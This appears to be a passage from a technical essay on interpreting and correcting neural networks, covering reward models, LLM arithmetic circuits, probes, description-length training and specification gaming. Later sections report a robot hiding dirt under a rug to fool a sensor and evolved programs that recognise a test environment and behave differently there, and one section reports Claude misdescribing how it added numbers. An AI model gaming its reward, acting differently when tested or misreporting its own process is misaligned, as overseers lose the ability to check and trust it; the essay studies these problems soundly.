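| No goal in the grid | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | 0 | large negative number |

The first two results confirm the conjecture, and the third shows it was incomplete. The output becomes strongly negative when many goals are visible, rather than stopping at 0, so the network works more like a crude goal counter with its sign reversed.

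The researchers next trained agents in a grid with a goal in both corners. The true reward was 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, while the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Agents trained on the learned reward still earned almost as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. With only two reward values, any reward that keeps their order is a scaled and shifted version of the original, and reaching a goal still gave the highest reward.

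The rule also predicts that training would fail if the grid contained an object that removes every goal when the agent reaches it. The learned reward for reaching this object would be 1, so training would steer the agent to it, even though it isn't a goal and earns no true reward. Michaud and colleagues describe this environment but didn't build it. The prediction is still well supported, because the network gives the reward for a hand-made transition without a goal.

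They also trained networks to predict the reward in two Atari games, and blurred regions of the screen one at a time to find which mattered. The ball mattered most in Breakout, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest. Seaquest's display changes at the moment the player scores, so a network can predict the reward by detecting any change in those pixels, but Breakout's changes one step too late to help. When they removed the score displays, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

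An agent trained on the noisy Seaquest reward scored 540 points, compared with 712 for one trained with the display in place. Agents trained on the true reward lost more points when the display was removed, falling from 1,746 to 934, so the noise may not explain much of the first agent's lower score. Saliency maps can't settle such questions because they don't distinguish output changes that affect the best policy from those that don't. Doubling all the rewards changes every output but not the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states changes few outputs but can change the policy completely. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods can miss problems and give engineers a false sense of security.

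### An ordering of numbers that nobody trained

Inspection can also find a quantity that a network never outputs. In *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, Kondapaneni and Perona (2024) used gradient descent to train a network to tell three actions apart. The network received images of a scene before and after an action, which added a square, removed one, or shook the scene so that the squares moved. Training scenes had at most three squares, and the only labels were "put", "take" and "shake". The first part of the network turned each image into a short list of numbers, called its embedding. The second part compared the two embeddings to identify the action.

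The network got fewer than 1% of the actions wrong in new scenes with up to three squares, and did steadily worse with more. But when the researchers plotted the embeddings of images with up to 30 squares, the points lay along a line, almost perfectly in order of number. Someone who tested only the network's answers would probably conclude that it had learned nothing about larger numbers.

Reading a number from this line required a zero and a unit. All empty images are identical and so share a single point, which served as zero. The unit was the distance from that point to the images with one square. Estimates on this scale were within about 10 to 15% of the right number but tended to be too low, more so for larger numbers.

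Finding these two constants didn't require labelled images, because a standard clustering program separated the empty images and the images of single squares from the rest. But the researchers decided to call those groups 0 and 1, and they assumed that distance along the line is proportional to number. The growing underestimate suggests that it isn't exactly proportional.

The training couldn't have determined the scale either. If we doubled every embedding and halved the weights that the second part of the network applies to it, every answer would stay the same. Changing a bias could cancel a constant shift in the same way. The score for naming actions therefore doesn't depend on the embedding's scale or offset, much as comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine a reward model's offset.

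The ordering might still come from something other than number. In the harder of two versions, the squares varied from 10 to 30 pixels in width and from about 10% to 100% in contrast, which made overall brightness a poor guide in training. Kondapaneni and Perona looked for another image property that could explain the ordering but found none convincing. However, 30 squares of random size will nearly always cover more area than five, so the separation of the smallest numbers is stronger evidence against an area rule than the long line is.

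### Accurate formulas and recovered formulas

An evolved formula is the learned rule written out, so no saliency maps are needed to read it. Formula search can therefore show how often accurate outputs come from the right rule. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 search programs, some of them evolutionary, on 50 problems with known formulas. It scored each program's accuracy on new points from the training distribution and on points from outside it. A separate score measured how closely the program's formulas matched the true ones, with the language model Claude Opus 5 judging whether two formulas were equivalent.

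The two accuracy scores ranked the programs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation between accuracy and recovery of the formula was only 0.57 to 0.64. Four of the programs show how far the scores can diverge (all are out of 100):

| Program | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy outside it | Formula recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | 78 | 73 | 42 |
| FePySR | 60 | 55 | 48 |
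| RAG-SR | 49 | 35 | 21 |
| DSO | 39 | 34 | 43 |

DSO ranked eleventh for accuracy on the training distribution and third for recovery. Testing on more distant points would not have revealed this difference, since it gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary test. These correlations are between programs and don't show how often an accurate formula is wrong.

Some failures of recovery are also harmless. For the target sin(x₁) + sin(x₂²), one run returned the intended formula with an added offset of about 0.000000012. Its error was negligible both inside and outside the training distribution, but Claude judged the two formulas not equivalent, so the run scored 0.49 for recovery instead of 1.

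A formula with the wrong shape can look accurate too. For x between 0 and 0.5, x − x³/6 differs from sin(x) by less than 0.0003, but at x = 3 it gives −1.5, where the sine is about 0.14. Reading the two formulas shows that the error from the added constant will stay the same, while the error of x − x³/6 will grow as x moves away from 0.

### How language models add

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that its last digit was 5. Together, these results identify the sum as 95. The textbook method instead adds each column from right to left and carries a 1 when a column reaches ten.

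When asked how it got the answer, the model described the textbook method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A designer who accepted the model's account would misunderstand how it computed this sum, even though the answer was correct.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix. The cyclic part works like a clock face with ten positions, where moving 6 places from the top and then another 9 ends at position 5, the last digit of 15. A helix also has a direction along which numbers keep growing, so it represents both a number's size and its place in a cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers. Their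 account differs from Anthropic's, which is of different models, but both involve size and cycles, and neither matches the textbook method.

Other work finds something closer to column-by-column arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of components for the different digit positions of the answer. Carries are difficult for a model that writes its answer from left to right, because the first digit can depend on carries from later columns. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models use a simple heuristic, looking only one column ahead.

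In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens add up to 9, so whether there is a carry into the hundreds depends on the units. A model that looks only at the tens to work out that carry can't tell whether the answer, 402, starts with 3 or 4. With two numbers, a column is ambiguous only if its digits add up to 9, which happens for 10% of random columns. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2, so any column whose sum ends in 8 or 9 is ambiguous, and the share rises to 20%. With four numbers, it is 30%.

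*The Lookahead Limitation* reports that models' accuracy fell as the number of addends grew, in line with the heuristic's limits, regardless of how a model splits up its input. *AI-rithmetic* found that wrong carries in long sums occurred in columns that added up to 9 or 10. The heuristic may explain the errors at 9, but not those at 10, because a sum of 10 always produces a carry.

### Testing an explanation by changing the network

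Researchers build these explanations from a limited set of examples, and an explanation that fits those examples could fail on others, just as network D's area rule fits every picture of unit dots but can fail on dots of other sizes. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools, and that understanding one prompt takes a few hours of human effort.

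The usual reply is to change values inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for inspection methods, tests the textbook carry this way. If certain internal values hold the carry, then copying them from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25, which has one, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The pair is well chosen because rival explanations predict other answers. The result would be 47 if the copied values held the last digit, and 77 if they held the whole sum.

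Across the benchmark's several methods for finding such values, swaps at the best layer gave the predicted answer at most 44% of the time in Gemma 2 and 65% in Llama 3.1. The figure was up to 88% for a different hypothesis, that models answering multiple-choice questions first compute the position of the right choice. The carry results are therefore only weak evidence that these models store a single textbook carry, especially in Gemma 2.

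The models may still represent carries in another form or in places that the methods didn't search. *The Lookahead Limitation* found a circuit that passes on information about carries from the next column, and its interventions confirmed that this circuit affects the answer. *MIB* also left out every sum that a model got wrong, so even a perfect score would not have explained the model's errors.

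An intervention is most convincing when it works on a kind of input that the explanation didn't come from. Researchers' explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in a journal citation, where the model had to supply a year and 1995 fitted the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the year changed to 1998.

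### Counts that the model holds but does not state

Interventions matter even more when researchers use a probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal values to recover some quantity. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) used probes on models that answer questions about images, and recovered counts that differed from the ones the models stated. To test whether one model, InternVL2-1B, used this information, the researchers pushed its internal values along the direction the probe had found. Its answers changed, although the effect depended on the set of pictures and the strength of the push.

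Dai and Fan got a more complicated result when they looked inside six open models, with 20 to 120 billion weights, as the models counted identical items. For lists short enough for a model to count reliably, a probe of an early layer gave exactly the right number 69 to 96% of the time. For lists just beyond that limit, the probe's reading still rose with the true count, but in five of the models the slope was only 0.3 to 0.5 of its value for the shorter lists. At the last layer, the reading fell as the true count rose. The early layers therefore still held a weakened signal of the count, but it didn't reach the answer.

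The probe could read the count at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, but when Dai and Fan changed the count there, the answer almost never changed. Shifting the count in the middle layers, at the positions of all the items, moved the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added. Random shifts of matching size had little effect. The probe alone was therefore not enough to locate where the count affects the answer.

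Dai and Fan also copied the internal values of the last eight to twelve items from one list into another, leaving the text unchanged, and then let the model continue the list. If those values carry the running count, the model should continue from the count of the list they came from. gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the predicted count in 10 of 13 new cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Copying values from a list with the same count changed nothing. These results are good evidence that those values carry the running count, although the prediction was exactly right less than half the time for the last two models.

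## Correcting the network or its training

When a dot counter gives wrong numbers, the remedy depends on why training did not correct the error. Networks B and C report n + 1 and 2n, and these errors did not lower their correlation scores. A designer can repair them with a few trusted answers, or add a term to the score that penalises the errors. Network D reports total dot area, which training did not correct because every training dot had the same size, so the designer has to vary the sizes and train again. Other networks only approximate the rule, like the counter that loses 1% of its count at every step. Training on longer cases delays this kind of failure but does not prevent it, and some researchers argue that the training objective itself has to change.

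### Refitting the scale and offset

The easiest repair leaves the network unchanged and adds a decoder that undoes a scale *a* and an offset *b*, much as the formula searches rescaled their outputs after the last generation. Suppose the designer finds *a* and *b* from two hand-counted training pictures, one with one dot and the other with four.

| Network | a | b | Corrected answer, three dots of area 1 | Corrected answer, three dots of area 2 |
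|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

If the network's last step is a weighted sum plus a bias c, the designer can build the correction into the network by dividing the last weights by a and replacing c with (c − b)/a. For B, this only requires lowering one bias by 1.

Refitting doesn't help D on these pictures, and it can make D worse on others. If the trusted pictures show one dot of area 1 and four dots of area 2, D outputs 1 and 8, so a is 7/3 and b is −4/3. For three dots of area 1, D correctly output 3 before refitting, but after the correction it outputs about 1.9.

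A designer who would rather retrain the network can add a measure of absolute error to the score. If fitness is the correlation minus one tenth of the mean squared error, A and D score 1 on the unit dots, B scores 0.9 and C scores −0.1. Selection then removes B and C but not D, which still scores the same as A. On the mixed set, where half the pictures have dots of area 2, D's fitness drops to about 0.24. Even then, a network that can only add up dark pixels may need new connections or units before it can count.

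### A correct counter that training moves away from

Neither remedy fixes a leak. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argue that the usual training objectives cause networks to learn approximate counters, rather than bad luck or too little training. In their task, each string is n letters "a" followed by n letters "b". An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, reads the string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol or the end of the string. Short strings were the most common in training, and the longest had n = 21.

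They first built a correct LSTM by hand. One number in its memory goes up by 1 for each "a" and down by 1 for each "b". To preserve this count, the gate that controls forgetting must equal 1, but a gate's value only approaches 1 as its input grows. With an input of 5 it is 0.993, so the count would lose 0.7% at every step. The hand-built network uses an input of 127, which brings the gate within 10⁻⁵⁵ of 1. The computer rounds this to 1, and the network gives the right probabilities for any n.

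They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent, in 3,360 configurations that differed in the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties and the stopping rule. They kept the network that did best on validation strings with n from 22 to 71. It was correct up to n = 72 and first failed at 73, where it began to accept strings with one "b" too few. Part of its memory worked as an imperfect counter.

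In tests with n from 1 to 1,500, the trained network got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. But if it fails on every string from n = 73 onwards, it gets only about 5% of the strings entirely right.

Designers often add a penalty on the size of the weights to discourage a network from memorising its training data. An L1 penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty uses their squares instead. Both penalties are large for the hand-built network, which has sixteen weights of size 127 or 254. With λ at 0.1, those sixteen weights alone add more than 240 to the loss under L1, while the prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.36. Shrinking the gate weights therefore lowers the loss, even after the leak has opened.

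The table gives the lowest training loss that Lan, Chemla and Katzir found in the region around each network:

| Objective | Around the hand-built network | Around the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Dropping the penalty doesn't make the correct network an optimum either. A network trained with no penalty and no early stopping reached an error of 0.357, slightly below the correct network's, by fitting chance patterns in the training sample. Its test accuracy was only 65%.

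### Charging for the length of a description

The last row of the table uses the minimum description length principle, which minimises the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the training data given the network's predictions. Better predictions shorten the second part, which is the ordinary prediction error summed over the data.

The researchers count the bits in a network by writing each weight as a fraction. For example, the code for +2/5 starts with a 1 for the plus sign. The number 2 is 10 in binary, which has two digits, so its code is two 1s, a 0 as separator, and then the digits: 11010. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The whole weight takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

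By the same method, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits to encode and a weight of 0.473, or 473/1000, takes 41. An L1 penalty, by contrast, is about 270 times larger for 127 than for 0.473. Description length penalises precision rather than size, so a very specific weight reduces the total only if it saves more bits in the data than it takes to encode. Under this measure, the hand-built LSTM, with its few large round weights, becomes a local minimum.

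This is good evidence about the neighbourhood of each network, but weaker evidence about the rest of the parameter space. The researchers evaluated 51 by 51 points on a plane through each network, and they acknowledge that a faulty network elsewhere could have a shorter description. The L1 and L2 penalties are also large partly because the network is an LSTM, whose gates need large inputs. A simple ReLU counter with a recurrent weight of exactly 1 would have a much smaller penalty.

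### Networks evolved to be short

Description length changes in jumps when the fraction encoding a weight changes, so it has no useful gradient. Lan, Geyer and colleagues therefore used neuroevolution to minimise it in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). They evolved a population of 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations, divided into 250 groups that occasionally exchanged members. The networks started without hidden units. Mutations added or removed units and connections, changed activation functions, and altered the numerators and denominators of weights.

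The network that evolved for n "a"s followed by n "b"s has a single hidden unit, which adds 1 for each "a" and subtracts 1 for each "b". Its three outputs stand for "a", "b" and the end of the string. The program sets negative outputs to zero and divides the rest by their sum to get probabilities. The output for "b" is 1 while "b"s remain to come and becomes 0 when the count returns to zero. The output for the end of the string, which is always about 0.0000003, is then the only positive one, so its probability becomes 1.

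Tracing the units through each phase of the string proves the network correct for every length, because the argument does not depend on n. The error in the probabilities is below one in a million. For n "a"s followed by 2n "b"s, evolution produced almost the same network, with a hidden unit that adds 2 for each "a".

Lan, Geyer and colleagues also proved that one of their networks adds binary numbers of any length. They trained it on all pairs of numbers up to 20. At each step it reads one digit from each number, starting from the right. One unit adds the two digits and the carry, and another halves the sum and rounds down to get the next carry. The output is the sum minus twice the next carry. For example, if both digits and the carry are 1, the sum is 3, the next carry is 1 and the output is 1.

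Similar theorems exist for three other languages, though two are less exact. For example, the network for matched brackets always correctly identifies whether a closing bracket is allowed, but its probability for another opening bracket drifts as the number of open brackets grows.

None of the ordinary recurrent networks trained for comparison, in 84 configurations, reached 100% on any task. The best scored 99.8% on n "a"s followed by n "b"s, but a network that predicted "a" at the start and "b" at every later step would score about the same. The score counts only the symbols that can be predicted with certainty, and the test strings had about 520 "b"s on average, so such a network would miss only the end of each string.

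The evolutionary search also had failures, finding no perfect network for four letters repeated equally often or for nested brackets of two kinds. For the brackets, the researchers had designed a correct network by hand, with a description length of 147,804 bits, against 148,497 for the best evolved one. The correct network therefore scored better on the objective, so the failure came from the search.

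### Does the objective keep a correct network correct?

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, put correct networks into the starting population and looked at what evolution did to them. They used six languages, including both kinds of bracket language and a small fragment of English. The table shows the largest gap, over the six languages, between a final network's prediction error on test strings and the lowest possible error:

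| Added to the prediction error | Evolving structure and weights | Evolving weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| L1 penalty | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| L2 penalty | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| Nothing, but with a limit on size | 39.4% | 38.4% |

The advantage comes mostly from the harder languages. When only the weights could change, the gap for the language of n "a"s followed by n "b"s was at most 0.2% under every objective.

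Gradient descent also moved correct networks away from the optimum on all three languages where the researchers could apply it. The networks drifted by at most 0.2 percentage points without a penalty and by up to about 4 points with one. The researchers tried only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might cause less drift.

Minimizing description length didn't always keep the correct network either. For strings with two kinds of bracket, evolving only the weights produced a 490-bit network with no measurable error, but evolving the structure as well produced a 327-bit network with an error 2.0% above the optimum. The second network was 163 bits shorter, and describing the training data with it took only about 9 more bits. If that 9-bit difference grows in proportion to the data, the 490-bit network would give the shorter total description only with about 19 times as many strings.

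The search also takes a lot of computation. Each evolutionary run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks were far smaller than those in ordinary use. The gradient-descent runs finished in under an hour on a personal computer.

A differentiable version of the objective would avoid that problem. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed one for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. It rewards weights that cluster around a few values. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. A network that started from hand-set weights had a description of about 870 bits and was right on all the longer test strings. One that started from random weights ended at about 2.8 million bits and got 60.4% of them right, barely better than the 56.4% from ordinary training. The correct network scores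 far better on the new objective, but gradient descent didn't find it from random weights.

Other recent work approximates description length or only measures it. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains with a differentiable penalty on the number of active terms, but doesn't present the penalty as a complete description-length code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's description length from how well it predicts each new batch of labels during training. On two sets of photographs, the estimate correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. The estimate could help a designer choose between trained networks, but it isn't evidence that any of them has learned an exact rule.

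### Training on the steps, or writing the weights

A designer can also keep an ordinary objective and give the network more information. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent networks by gradient descent to imitate an expert program that does arithmetic on a grid. The training data recorded what the program read, what it wrote and where it moved at each step, but not its internal state. A network trained on 250 such traces of decimal addition, with numbers of at most three digits, passed tests on 5,000-digit numbers.

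The researchers also extracted simple step-by-step programs from the trained networks and proved those programs correct for numbers of any length. Their proofs for the networks themselves rest on further assumptions, which they checked by experiment. The method requires someone who can already carry out the rule step by step. For dot counting, a person might supply the traces by pointing to each dot in turn.

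Language models can now edit a network's weights without training. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra small networks to build, repair or analyse. In one task, the model had to adapt a classifier to a new sensor that rotated, scaled and shifted its readings by unknown amounts, so the scale and offset were at the input instead of the output. It received at most 64 unlabelled readings and succeeded in 47 of 49 cases. In another task, it rewrote counting networks in a different architecture, and all 40 stayed exact throughout tests of up to about a million steps.

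GPT-6 Astra did much worse at repairing networks that had to work on photographs it couldn't see, succeeding in 25 of 79 cases. Many of these networks had been trained further on wrongly labelled photographs. In the group of tasks with the most failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the size of each repair by judgement and never ran the repaired network. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 14 of 15 photograph tasks. GPT-6 Astra had solved one of the 15, but the researchers had picked those tasks because it did badly on them.

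Further training can damage a correctly written network. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes networks that language models wrote to play games with known rules. One update with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, removed most of a written network's success. The hand-built LSTM's problem was that nearby networks scored better on its training objective. In this case, a single badly sized step might explain the damage. Whatever the cause, a designer should test a written network again after any training.

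### A penalty for a known loophole

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, designed a task in which the stated reward differs from the true one, so that a remedy's effect on the gap can be measured exactly. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and this count rises whether the robot picks up dirt or covers it with a rug. The stated reward is the change in the count, plus potential-based shaping to speed up learning. The true reward is the number of units the robot delivers to the bin.

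After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's reward, the robot covered two units of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward whenever the robot covered a unit, so covering one now earned 1 − 2 = −1. Osei also subtracted 2 if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end of the episode. After 800 episodes with these penalties, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

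The penalised events account for the whole gap between the two rewards. Every unit that disappears from the sensor's view ends up covered, delivered or still in the robot's possession, so

rise in the sensor's count = deliveries + penalised events.

For the second robot, this gives 3 = 2 + 1. The paper reports that the penalty eliminated both covering and failing to deliver, but its own figures contradict this. The robot covered nothing, so the one penalised event must be a unit that it picked up and never delivered. (The paper also gives both robots a final sensor count of 23. The first robot's should be 22, because the count starts at 20 and rose by 2.)

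The penalty probably wasn't enough by itself. Half of each training batch for the second robot came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the first robot. Osei also used a single layout and knew both loopholes when designing the penalty. A strict limit of K penalised events would guarantee that deliveries are at least the rise in the count minus K. But Osei didn't train a robot under such a limit, and a robot that did nothing would also satisfy it.

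### Revised scores that failed again

Designers usually discover loopholes one at a time, and closing one can open another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, that could jump. Fitness was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Many of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm. But evolution sometimes produced a tall tower that never moved. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm raises it to about 14.5 cm, while a 30 cm tower has it at 15 cm without jumping.

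Krcah then changed the fitness to the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. A tower's bottom block stays on the ground, so towers could no longer score well by standing still. Some of the new creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Krcah watched them and saw that they had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The revised score still measured only one part of the body. These creatures would probably have scored low on a measure based on the lowest point of the whole body at each moment, since their heads were falling as their feet rose.

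Charles Ofria's case involved self-copying computer programs, not neural networks. To study how these programs cope with frequent mutations, Ofria had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, which distinguished it from normal conditions, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

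To fix this, Ofria drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, half of its descendants could copy themselves faster in normal conditions.

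Repeating the test would have lowered those odds, to about 3% for five independent tests. But an organism that performed the tasks a tenth of the time would still pass five tests 59% of the time, so selection might have favoured organisms that performed the tasks less often. Ofria eventually tracked copying rates along each line of descent under normal conditions, and deleted any organism as soon as it would have outpaced its ancestors. An organism could no longer pass by behaving differently in the test, because Ofria was now measuring the behaviour he wanted to control.
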